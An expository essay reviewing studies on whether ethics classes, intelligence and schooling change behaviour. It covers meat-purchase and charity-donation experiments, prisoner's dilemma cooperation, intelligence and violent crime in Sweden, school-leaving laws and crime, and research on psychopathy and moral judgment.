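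If the argument had worked mainly by convincing students that eating meat is wrong, those it convinced should have changed their diets most. But in the first study, students' opinions after the class correlated only weakly (-0.13) with the share of their purchases that contained meat, accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students who already disapproved of eating meat may have made a definite plan, such as having the vegetarian lunch tomorrow. Others may have found ham less appetising. Neither experiment included a group that learned the facts about factory farms without the moral argument, so nobody knows how much the argument added.

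### A lecture on climate and health

In Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante's *Eating to Save The Planet*, economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles also bought less meat after a single lecture. Five of ten classes, chosen at random, heard a lecture about meat, and the other five heard one on another subject. Over the following academic year, the chance that a meal contained meat fell by 4.6 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, with a stronger effect in the first semester. According to the 2023 Riverside paper, the change had faded almost completely by the end of that year.

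The effect persisted over three years. Jalil and colleagues (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, estimated reductions of 4.6, 6.4 and 9.7 points in successive years. The apparent growth is partly due to students leaving the college, because those who stayed had responded more strongly from the beginning. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points. The three-year average was 5.6 points, but with only ten classes in the study, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9.

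This is the best evidence that a single class can have a lasting effect on behaviour, but the class didn't teach moral philosophy. The lecturer spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, handed out a list of plant-based meals served in the dining halls, and ended by urging students to eat less meat. Students had a reason to comply even if they cared only about avoiding heart disease.

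### Professional ethics and economics courses

The evidence that courses in business and medical ethics make students behave better at work is weak, although universities often justify the courses this way. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, studies of these courses tend to find modest effects or none, even though flaws in their methods should make the courses look more effective than they are. Most of the studies rely on what students say they would do or on how they behave in a laboratory. A review of ethics teaching in the sciences did not use conduct as a measure of success, because nearly all the studies had tested reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of the rules. An exam can show that a future accountant has learned to recognise a conflict of interest, but few researchers have checked how students behave years later at work.

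Some teaching might even make people behave worse. Economics courses often start from the assumption that people pursue their own interests, and students might come to see this as normal or sensible. In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), economics students were more likely than others to betray a partner in a game where each player earned more by betraying, but both earned less if both betrayed than if neither did. But this may be because selfish students are drawn to economics. Frey and Meier (2003) studied voluntary gifts by students at the University of Zurich to two funds for other students, and concluded that economics students gave less because less generous students chose the subject, not because of what they learned.

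### Arguments for giving to charity

Donation experiments let researchers test the effect of an argument separately from the rest of a class. In a common design, people read a text online and learn that they have a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. Before finding out whether they have won, they decide how much of the money they would give to charity.

The philosopher Christopher McVey compared how a Singer-style argument and a true story affected donations to charity. The story was about Mamtha, a ten-year-old girl whose family had been freed from slavery in a sand mine with a charity's help. Schwitzgebel reports in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) that people who read the argument gave about $4 on average, the same as people who read a passage from a school physics textbook. Those who read the story gave about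 $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. Across the four experiments in Schwitzgebel, McVey and May's *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), all of the stories but only some of the arguments tended to increase donations.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then held a contest to find an argument that would increase charitable giving, and received 90 entries. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, 2,161 people read one of five promising arguments or a control text, and those who read an argument gave about $1 more. A second study tested all 90 on 8,982 people. The most effective arguments included a reference to children, a description of what a donation would achieve, or the point that a small sacrifice could do a great deal of good.

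In an early analysis of the second study, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), Schwitzgebel reports that readers of the most successful argument gave $4.88 on average, while readers of the others gave $3.40. Only about 100 people read each of the 90 arguments, so the top result was probably due in part to luck. The most successful argument compared distant children with a child drowning in a nearby pond and included the claim that $5 would buy a mosquito net. It was a real argument, but it also had much of what a story would offer, including a child in danger and a way to help.

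*Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) likewise found that a Singer-style argument raised donations above the control group's, while a recipient's personal testimony raised them most. Figures on the results of a cash-transfer programme also raised donations. But when the researchers altered the figures to show that the programme barely helped anyone, people gave about as much as when the figures showed that it helped a great deal. They seem to have responded to the presence of numbers rather than to what the numbers showed.

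Promising an extra dollar in these experiments costs only ten cents on average, because nine out of ten people win nothing. A teacher who commented on the 2024 analysis had seen several students start giving after reading Singer, but those the teacher checked on later had not continued after the semester. In the Riverside experiment, students who had studied Singer's article were less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the demand, or realised how much they would have to give up.

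### Why students changed when ethicists did not

Eating meat was a favourable topic for finding an effect. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because Californian students' opinions on it were varied and probably unstable. They assigned reading on only one side, though the assistants raised objections. Most philosophers who write about factory farming think it better to eat less factory-farmed meat, so a good discussion was likely to push students in one direction. A class on abortion might change just as many minds, but in opposite directions, leaving the average opinion unchanged.

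Acting on the argument was also easy. A student could take the cheese quesadilla instead of the chicken sandwich at no extra cost and go back to chicken the next day. Giving a tenth of one's salary to charity every year is much harder, however good the argument for it.

Unlike these students, professors have had decades to encounter the arguments. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that they may already have made whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire back when they were undergraduates. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared ethicists with other professors, many of whom, especially those in philosophy, had probably also encountered the case against eating meat. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of further study, which could be close to zero even if the first class had a real effect.

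Peer influence may also explain part of the difference. A student who hears classmates take vegetarianism seriously may decide it is more normal than it seemed, whereas an ethicist's conclusions do not change what her colleagues eat.

The follow-ups in the Riverside experiments lasted only weeks or months, so any students who later became professors might have returned to their old habits by then. The Occidental results make this less likely, but keeping a habit for three years in the same dining halls is still much easier than keeping it throughout a career.

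The findings also conflict less than they seem to. The students' meat purchases fell by only a few percentage points, and the survey of American professors was too small to reliably detect a difference that small. In the survey, fewer ethicists than professors outside philosophy had eaten meat the evening before. That gap could be chance, but it is about as large as the drop in meat among the students' larger purchases.

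## Why abler and better schooled people cooperate more and offend less

General intelligence and ordinary schooling are more clearly linked to good conduct than ethics training is. More intelligent people cooperate more in some experiments, and men with higher test scores have fewer convictions for violence. Economists have also shown that keeping teenagers in school longer reduces crime. But people can behave better without caring more about others. For example, a thief who finds a well-paid job may stop stealing without thinking any worse of theft.

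### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2015), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the following payoffs, in units worth 0.4 pence each:

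| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, so someone who plays only once and cares only about money should defect. But if both players defect, they get 25 each, instead of the 48 each they would get if both cooperated.

Repeating the game can make cooperation pay, because a partner can punish a betrayal in later rounds. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. Call the payoff for betraying a cooperator T (temptation), the payoff for mutual cooperation R (reward) and the payoff for mutual defection P (punishment). A player who always cooperates can expect R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). One who defects from the start gets T once and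 then P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. Proto and colleagues ran one version of the game with a 75 per cent chance of another round and one with a 50 per cent chance, both far above the threshold. At 75 per cent, a player facing this kind of partner can expect to earn 192 units by cooperating and 125 by defecting. At 50 per cent, the figures are 96 and 75.

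However, meeting the threshold means only that cooperation can last between players who expect it of each other. Two players who expect each other to defect also have no reason to change. A player who doesn't know what the partner will do risks getting 12 in the first round instead of 25 by cooperating. If the partner either always defects or follows the strategy described above, then with these payoffs cooperating earns more on average once the chance of a cooperative partner exceeds about 16 per cent in the longer game and 38 per cent in the shorter one. Cooperation therefore takes more trust when the game is likely to end soon, even though it could be worthwhile in both versions.

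### How the more intelligent groups came to cooperate

In the longer game, Proto and colleagues tested 130 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. The participants first took a test of 30 puzzles, with 30 seconds to choose the missing piece of each pattern. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one room and the rest in another, without knowing how the researchers had divided them. The high scorers had solved 20 puzzles on average and the others 14, but the two groups had similar personalities and attitudes to risk. Everyone played many repeated games, each with a new partner.

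For about the first 20 rounds, the groups cooperated equally often. Then almost everyone in the high-scoring groups came to cooperate, while cooperation declined slightly in the others. Over the whole session, high scorers cooperated in nearly 80 per cent of the opening rounds of their games, and low scorers in just over half. Proto and colleagues estimated that, by the last five games, about half of the low scorers followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with almost none of the high scorers.

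The high scorers seem to have learned what worked. They became more likely to return a partner's cooperation as the session went on, and low scorers did not. Neither group became more forgiving. Personality made little difference, and people who scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes kindness and trust, were if anything less likely to open with cooperation. This makes it unlikely that the successful groups did well simply because their members were kinder.

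Proto and colleagues tested another 60 people in the shorter game, and the high scorers' advantage disappeared. Cooperation declined in every group, and the low scorers cooperated slightly more than the high scorers. In the sessions where participants knew how they had been grouped, low scorers cooperated in 30 per cent of their choices and high scorers in 17 per cent. A participant in one low-scoring session shouted "Lets Cooperate!", so the researchers had to stop that session early.

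The shorter game requires more trust, which is a better explanation for this collapse than the threshold of 0.08. The threshold does not explain the collapse, because a 50 per cent chance of another round is well above it, or why the groups differed in the longer game, where both had the same payoffs. Low scorers also kept cooperating for longer with partners who had just betrayed them, which may be why they cooperated more overall.

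These results are consistent with the high scorers cooperating for their own benefit, like the grocer who gives honest change. If they had cooperated mainly out of concern for their partners, they should have kept doing so in the shorter game, where a partner lost just as much from a betrayal. But the experiment had only eight sessions of the longer game and four of the shorter one. People in the same session influence one another, so a few stubborn defectors could have changed the whole session. The low scorers were also mostly university students, and the general population might behave differently.

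Garett Jones (2008) found a similar pattern when he compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities. Proto and colleagues report that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every additional 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Students at different universities also differed in family income and much else, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment that groups people by their own scores.

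### Games played once and gifts to charity

Single-round games are a better test of concern for others, because the partner cannot later repay a kindness or punish a betrayal. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to transfer to another, who then decides how much to send back. A second player who cares only about money should send back nothing, and a first player who expects this should transfer nothing.

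Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) found that people with higher IQ scores transferred more as first players. As second players, they sent back more than others did when the first player had been generous, and less when not. Proto and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what you would expect if intelligence simply brought people closer to the self-interested solution.

The first player's generosity may still be a good investment, since people can profit from trusting others if they correctly expect repayment. The second player doesn't profit from repaying, and may do so out of a sense of fairness or a habit learned in ordinary life, where people usually meet again. But higher scorers also returned less to ungenerous partners, so the result is better evidence that intelligent people reciprocate than that they are kind to everyone.

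Gifts to charity usually bring the giver even less in return. René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking reviewed research on giving in 2011 and found that better-educated people gave more in most studies. But better-educated people also tend to earn more, and a gift of $200 is a smaller sacrifice for a surgeon than for a cleaner, so this link is weak evidence that education makes people more generous.

Psychologists also disagree about whether thinking makes people more or less cooperative. If people cooperate on impulse and see only after thinking that they could gain by betraying others, better reasoning might make them more selfish. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) asked people to contribute to a common fund, which helped the group but cost the giver money. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment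 and found almost no difference between the two groups when they counted everyone. The hurried group gave more only when the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time rules, including about two-thirds of the hurried group. People who can decide that fast may differ from the rest in other ways, so the replication gives little support to the idea that deciding quickly makes people more generous.

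In the repeated games at Warwick, quick cooperation seems to have been learned. High scorers in the longer game took about two seconds longer to defect than to cooperate, while low scorers took about the same time to do either. High scorers did not take longer to defect in the shorter game, where cooperation never became normal. Someone who cooperates without thinking may therefore have learned to do so because it benefited them.

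### Intelligence and violent crime

Nearly all young Swedish men once had to report for military service, where they took an intelligence test. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, linked the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to criminal records up to 2009. They counted convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual offences. The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Among the men they later compared with their brothers, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and the others 5.2.

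The coefficient linking ability to violent convictions was -0.19 for each point on the scale. This is not a correlation. If men with a certain score have a 5 per cent chance of a violent conviction, the coefficient implies about a 10 per cent chance for men who score two points (one standard deviation) lower. Accounting for family income, the size of the home town and whether the mother was single only changed the coefficient to -0.18.

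Families with the same income can still differ in other ways, such as how the parents treat their children, so Frisell and colleagues compared brothers. If family differences fully explained the link between ability and convictions, the less able of two brothers should be no more likely than the other to have a conviction.

| Pairs compared | Ordinary comparison | Comparison within pairs |
|---|---|---|
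| Full brothers | -0.19 | -0.10 |
| Half-brothers raised together | -0.18 | -0.13 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | -0.18 | -0.16 |

With a coefficient of -0.10, the man who scores two points lower has about a 7 per cent chance of a conviction instead of 10. Part of this drop comes from errors in the test. Brothers usually have similar ability, so luck on the day accounts for more of the difference between their scores than between strangers' scores. Frisell and colleagues estimate that this alone would shrink the coefficient for full brothers to between -0.17 and -0.14. The rest of the drop suggests that something brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them, affects both ability and violence.

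Frisell and colleagues conclude that the childhood environment does not explain most of the link between low ability and violence. But this does not prove that low ability causes violence, because brothers also differ in other ways that could affect both their ability and their violence. For example, one brother may be more impulsive or have more of the callousness found in psychopathy. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them does not rule out genetic causes.

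Comparing siblings can also make a link disappear. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of more than 650,000 people in Finland, found that each additional $15,000 of family income went with a 23 per cent lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The study found no such link when it compared siblings who had grown up when the family had different incomes. Comparing brothers nearly halved the link with ability but did not eliminate it, so that link is more robust than the one with income.

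Less intelligent offenders may also be easier to catch. *Violent Crime* (Frisell, 2012) cites Swedish surveys in which victims had reported only 34 per cent of assaults and 43 per cent of robberies to the police. About a fifth of the violent crimes reported led to a prosecution. Frisell and colleagues think detection probably explains part of the link between lower intelligence and offending, because less able offenders may be worse at deceiving the police or defending themselves in court.

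However, detection could explain the whole gap in convictions only if, among equally violent men, those one standard deviation lower in ability were about twice as likely to be convicted. Other studies have also found a link between ability and the crimes people admit to. Detection therefore probably exaggerates the difference in behaviour but doesn't explain all of it.

### What school-leaving laws show about crime

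People who leave school early commit more crime on average, but leaving school may not be the reason. A teenager who already makes money from theft has less reason to stay for a diploma, and one in a detention centre may be forced to leave school. To test whether leaving school causes crime, economists use changes in school attendance laws, the method Cavaillé and Marshall used to study attitudes to immigration.

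Lochner and Moretti (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, studied American men aged 20 to 60 in the censuses of 1960, 1970 and 1980, which recorded who was in prison. Between 1914 and 1974, states changed the number of years children had to attend school, at different times and sometimes lowering it. Lochner and Moretti matched each man to the law in his state of birth when he was 14. This let them compare men born in the same state a few years apart while allowing for differences between generations.

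Researchers first measure how much a change in the law alters schooling, and then how much it alters crime. Suppose a law raises average schooling by only a fifth of a year, because most pupils would have stayed anyway, and reduces the share of men in prison by 0.02 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a reduction of 0.1 percentage points for a full extra year of schooling. This is an average for people whose schooling the law changed, and is weak evidence about the effect of a university degree on someone who would never have left early.

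The calculation is valid only if the laws affected crime through schooling alone, so Lochner and Moretti looked for other explanations. Schooling did not rise noticeably in the 12 years before a state lengthened compulsory attendance, but it rose afterwards. The laws increased high school graduation and had little effect on college graduation, as one would expect if they kept reluctant teenagers in class. States that passed stricter laws did not hire more police at the same time.

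An extra year of school reduced the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.3 to 0.5 points for black men. Only about 0.8 per cent of white men and 3.6 per cent of black men without 12 years of schooling were in prison, and Lochner's *Education and crime* puts the reduction at 10 to 15 per cent of these rates. Simple comparisons of men with more and less schooling gave similar figures, so confounding seems to have been small.

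Better-educated men might also be better at avoiding prison, for example by hiring good lawyers. To check this, Lochner and Moretti used a survey that asked young people about their own crimes. Those with more schooling reported committing fewer violent and property crimes. People can lie in surveys, but their answers do not depend on how the police and courts treat them.

Later studies found similar effects elsewhere. According to Lochner, after the school-leaving age in England and Wales rose from 15 to 16 in the early 1970s, men had 20 to 30 per cent fewer property convictions for each extra year of schooling. The estimated effect on violent crime was smaller and could have been due to chance. In Sweden, where reforms in the 1950s and 1960s lengthened compulsory schooling from seven to nine years, an extra year reduced men's risk of a conviction by 7 per cent and of imprisonment by 16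 per cent.

In *Crime and Education* (2024), Machin and Sandi reviewed 13 studies of completed schooling and school-leaving ages in the United States, Britain, Sweden, Denmark, Italy and Australia. They conclude that longer schooling causes a lasting reduction in crime among people whom school-leaving laws keep in school. The published version, *Crime and education* (2025), says that some education policies have been effective at preventing crime in many countries.

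Machin and Sandi also warn that some of the harm may move into schools. In American states that raised the school leaving age to 18, high schools recorded 21 per cent more crime. They know of no study that has directly examined how these laws affect pupils who would have stayed anyway and now share a classroom with others who want to leave. Counting only street arrests could therefore make a law look more beneficial than it is.

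### Earnings, foresight and time off the streets

School could reduce crime without changing anyone's moral views. In Lochner and Moretti's simple model, people compare what they can earn from crime, minus the expected cost of punishment, with what they can earn from work. Suppose a man can make $30 an hour stealing and $10 an hour working. Each hour of theft carries a 1 per cent chance of a punishment that he would pay $2,500 to avoid, which is an expected cost of $25. But he gives future costs only half their weight, so he counts it as $12.50. He steals because the extra $20 an hour he makes from theft is more than that.

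If he had learned a trade that paid $20 an hour, stealing would be worth only $10 more than working, and he would take the job. He would also take the job at his old wage if school had taught him to count future losses at nine-tenths of their full value, because the punishment would then count as $22.50. Neither change requires him to care about the people he would have robbed.

Higher earnings seem to explain much of the effect of schooling on crime among men. Lochner and Moretti found that a one-year increase in a state's average schooling reduced men's arrests by 11 per cent or more. Lochner notes that multiplying the effect of schooling on wages by the effect of wages on crime gives a figure close to this. But the agreement may be partly a coincidence, since schooling could also change men's habits or friends.

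Higher earnings don't explain well why better-educated women commit fewer crimes. Cano-Urbina and Lochner (2019) found that a one-year increase in average schooling reduced women's arrests for violent and property crime by more than half between 1960 and 1990, although schooling had little effect on how much women worked. Better-educated women were more likely to marry, and their husbands were better educated and earned more. But schooling also reduced imprisonment among women of the same marital status, so marriage cannot be the whole explanation.

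Teenagers also have fewer opportunities for crime while they are in class. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2003) tested this by comparing school days with days when American schools closed for teacher training, which were not chosen by pupils. Youth property crime was 14 per cent lower when school was in session, but violent crime was 28 per cent higher. School evidently kept teenagers away from things to steal while bringing together people who might fight. If school had reduced crime mainly by making them more considerate, violence should not have risen on school days.

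Time in school during the teens may have lasting effects on offending. Bell, Costa and Machin (2022) studied changes to the school leaving age in American states and found about 6 per cent fewer arrests among young adults who had grown up under the stricter laws. According to Machin and Sandi, the three concluded that an important reason was that school had kept these people occupied in their teens, when the risk of offending is highest. A boy who gets through those years without an arrest may find it easier to get a job at 20, even if he learned little in the extra year of school.

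There is less direct evidence about foresight. Economists have suggested that education makes people more patient, but patient people may also choose more education. James Heckman and colleagues (2006) found that among men who started with the lowest scores, much higher noncognitive skills, such as persistence, went with a substantially lower risk of prison, while much higher cognitive skills went with only a slightly lower risk. This suggests that self-discipline may matter more than intelligence, at least among the men most likely to go to prison.

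Studies of school lotteries also suggest that schools can reduce crime without raising test scores. Pupils who won places at popular American schools by lottery committed less crime than those who lost, though they did not necessarily do better academically. In Charlotte, North Carolina, winning a place reduced crime among high-risk youths by about half. The better schools may have taught self-control or offered more law-abiding friends. Either could improve a teenager's behavior before changing his beliefs about right and wrong.

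School may also change what people want. Lochner (2008) mentions the possibility that education "socializes" people so that they prefer not to commit crimes. Pupils who spend years following rules and working with others may come to dislike cheating, even when they would gain from it. But studies of arrests cannot show whether people offend less for this reason or because they have become more afraid of prison. Fear of prison could also explain the fall in murder and assault, even though these crimes usually bring in no money, because someone with a good job loses more by going to prison for any crime.

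### White-collar crime

Fraud and embezzlement can help show whether educated people offend less because they earn more or because they are more honest. If schooling made people more honest, they should commit less of every kind of theft. *Education, Work, and Crime* (Lochner, 2004) distinguishes crimes that need little skill, such as stealing cars, from crimes such as forgery, fraud and embezzlement, where skill increases the profit. Schooling raises the wage that a car thief gives up without making him much better at stealing cars. It raises a fraudster's wage too, but it may raise the profits of fraud by as much or more.

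The evidence fits this account better than the idea that schooling makes people more honest in general. Lochner estimated that more schooling went with more arrests for white-collar crime, though the increase could have been due to chance. An extra year of average schooling went with about 6 per cent fewer arrests for burglary and larceny and 20 per cent fewer for car theft. Among women, schooling greatly reduced arrests for ordinary property crime but had little effect on arrests for white-collar crime.

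However, many white-collar crimes require a particular kind of job as well as skill. Only someone with access to a company's accounts, for example, can hide a false payment in them. Suppose schooling doubles the share of people whose jobs would let them embezzle, from 5 to 10 per cent, and halves the share of those people who do, from 2 to 1 per cent. One person in a thousand would embezzle with or without the schooling, so arrest figures would not change, even though people in those jobs had become half as likely to embezzle.

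Arrest figures can also err in the other direction, by understating white-collar crime among educated people. A skilled fraudster may be harder to catch, and the victims may never notice that money is missing. Schooling could therefore increase fraud without increasing arrests.

A result from Sweden suggests that schooling can reduce crimes that need skill as well as those that need little. Meghir, Palme and Schnabel found that a reform lengthening compulsory schooling lowered the rate of criminal convictions among the sons of men it affected by 0.8 percentage points, or about a third. The crimes affected included fraud and tax evasion. The fathers may have passed on more honest habits, but they may also have given their sons more money or attention. The sons of women affected by the same reform showed no such change, although it had a similar effect on their mothers' schooling.

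A better test would compare people with the same access to money but different amounts of schooling, such as bookkeepers in similar firms. If the better-educated bookkeepers stole less even when they earned the same and faced the same risk of discovery, higher pay and fewer opportunities could not explain the difference. Researchers would still need to find out whether the honest bookkeepers cared about their employers or were better at foreseeing the consequences of getting caught.

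## Psychopathy: intelligence without moral concern

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsive antisocial behavior. Psychopaths are often described as people who reason well and know what others consider wrong, but do not care. If that description fits even some of them, neither reasoning ability nor moral knowledge is enough to make a person care about others.

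### How psychologists measure psychopathy

In prisons and secure hospitals, the standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 characteristics 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers often count people who score at least 30 as psychopaths, but the traits vary by degree, so someone who scores 31 is not fundamentally different from someone who scores 29.

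The checklist has two parts, as Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits, including lying, manipulation, shallow emotions and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, including crime. Estimates of the share of people who are psychopaths range from about 1 to 4.5 per cent among adults in general and from 10 to 35 per cent among offenders.

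Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree that, for example, they enjoy manipulating others' feelings. Questionnaires are cheap and suit large samples, but people who lie habitually may also lie in their answers. In addition, few students or office workers have traits as extreme as those of a prisoner who scores 35 on the checklist.

Some psychologists think crime is a result of psychopathy and should not count as part of it. Only eight of the checklist's 20 items belong to Factor 1, so a remorseless, manipulative banker with full marks on those eight and zero on the rest would score 16, far below the usual cut-off. Counting crime also makes some findings partly circular, because high scorers will almost by definition have worse criminal records than low scorers.

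### The brilliant psychopath

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley shaped the modern idea of psychopathy with his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*, which listed "good intelligence" among a psychopath's characteristics. According to *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), Cleckley was mostly describing people who sounded intellectual, not people of high ability. Fiction went much further in portraying psychopaths as intelligent, with characters such as Hannibal Lecter, the cultured psychiatrist and murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs*.

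The image of the intelligent psychopath is plausible because complicated deceptions seem to require intelligence. But as Michels points out, a person who often tries to manipulate others may not be good at it.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, called the idea that highly intelligent people tend to be exploitative the "evil genius" hypothesis. They found no consistent link between intelligence and psychopathy in 48 samples, but they had left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, included all three groups. They combined 105 correlations between psychopathy and intelligence and also looked at the separate parts of psychopathy, for which they had fewer studies:

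| Part of psychopathy | Correlation with intelligence | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | -0.07 | No |
| Factor 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Factor 1: charm, lying and manipulation | 0.14 | Barely ruled out |
| Factor 1: lack of remorse and empathy | -0.16 | No |
| Factor 2 | -0.09 | No |
| Factor 2: impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle | -0.05 | Yes |
| Factor 2: antisocial behaviour | -0.12 | Yes |

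A correlation of -0.07 accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation. It means someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an IQ about one point below average. The link was stronger in samples of women (-0.19) than in samples of men (-0.03), where it could have been due to chance.

The positive figure for charm and manipulation is the table's only support for the idea that psychopaths are brilliant, and that support is weak. The figure only just reached statistical significance, and Michels found no link between that part of psychopathy and intelligence. The figure for remorse and empathy suggests that callous people are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than others.

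In Michels's meta-analysis of 143 studies and 34,253 people, psychopathy had a correlation of -0.075 with intelligence, which Michels considers too small to matter in practice. Factor 2 also had a small negative correlation with intelligence, perhaps because crime and impulsiveness are both associated with lower test scores.

Michels also obtained the original data from seven studies, mostly of offenders, and combined them into one set of 966 people. In most of the separate studies the correlation was around -0.1, but in the combined data it was -0.32. The people within each study may have been too alike for a link to show up. The difference may also have arisen because the studies drew on different kinds of institution. If one institution held people with high psychopathy scores and little schooling, and another held people with lower scores and more schooling, combining them would produce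 a correlation that existed in neither. The result from the 143 studies is therefore the better guide, although the true link may be somewhat stronger.

Intelligent psychopaths exist but are not typical. If psychopathy and IQ both follow a bell curve and correlate at -0.07, about 13 per cent of people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an IQ over 115, compared with 16 per cent of the whole population.

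### Psychopaths who stay out of prison

Many of these studies used convicted offenders, so they may have missed the most capable psychopaths. Someone clever enough to avoid conviction would not be in a prison sample, and would also score lower on the checklist because of their clean record. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93 per cent of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison or jail, on parole or on probation. By that estimate, few are outside the criminal justice system, but it depends on a checklist that gives points for crime, so it will tend to miss psychopaths who avoid conviction.

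However, intelligent people generally have fewer convictions, so prisons hold fewer of them, whether or not they are psychopaths. Comparing psychopaths with other prisoners is misleading mainly if intelligence keeps psychopaths out of prison more than it does other people. Selection can also make psychopaths look more intelligent. If some men are in prison because they are callous and others because they make poor decisions, the callous men will look intelligent next to the others, even if they are no more intelligent than people outside prison.

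Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the link between total psychopathy and intelligence did not clearly differ between prison, clinical and community samples. This makes it unlikely that many brilliant psychopaths are living outside prison. Surveys of the general public could still have missed a few in company boardrooms, because they include hardly anyone with extreme traits. But Michels knows of no convincing evidence that psychopathic people get ahead of others.

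Some questionnaires also count boldness, meaning social confidence and calm under pressure, as part of psychopathy. Boldness correlates at 0.15 with intelligence, so these questionnaires make psychopaths look somewhat more intelligent. But psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and a bold surgeon, for example, may care a great deal about her patients.

### Moral rules and conventional rules

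If psychopaths are about as intelligent as other people, they must differ in some other way. One suggestion is that they do not understand what makes an act morally wrong. Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* describes how psychologists have tested this with a task originally designed for children. Children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They treat the rule about talking as a convention, which an authority can change, and the rule about hair as moral.

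In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths treated conventions as moral rules, saying that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention harm to the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

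Blair thought the psychopaths could not tell the two kinds of rule apart and condemned everything to show that they had reformed. But a man who could tell them apart might have given the same answers if he thought they would help him get out.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task to prevent this. They made 109 prisoners choose which acts were moral wrongs and which only broke a convention, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning them all. Prisoners with high total psychopathy scores did as well as the rest. More intelligent prisoners tended to do better, and those who scored high on lack of remorse and empathy did somewhat worse. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link with the total score, but it was much larger than Blair's. If psychopaths were unable to tell moral rules from conventions,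 this study should have shown it.

### Knowing without caring

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands judged 21 moral dilemmas, including the trolley and footbridge cases. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, and were more willing to cause harm from a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than to push or hit someone. But the psychopaths' stress hormones did not rise during a stressful test, while the other groups' did.

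Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it. The study supports this only weakly. With 14 psychopaths, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and on four dilemmas the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to harm one person for the sake of others. The cut-off for psychopathy was also low, at 26 points. Participants answered the question "Would you X?", so they reported what they would do, not whether they thought it was right. The study also did not measure how much the men cared about their answers. Cima and colleagues inferred this from the men's crimes and weak emotional reactions.

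Tassy and colleagues (2013) found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that what people would do can differ from what they think is right. Among 102 students given moral dilemmas, those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the idea that psychopaths know what is right but don't care better than the Dutch study does, though few of the students can have been psychopaths in Hare's sense.

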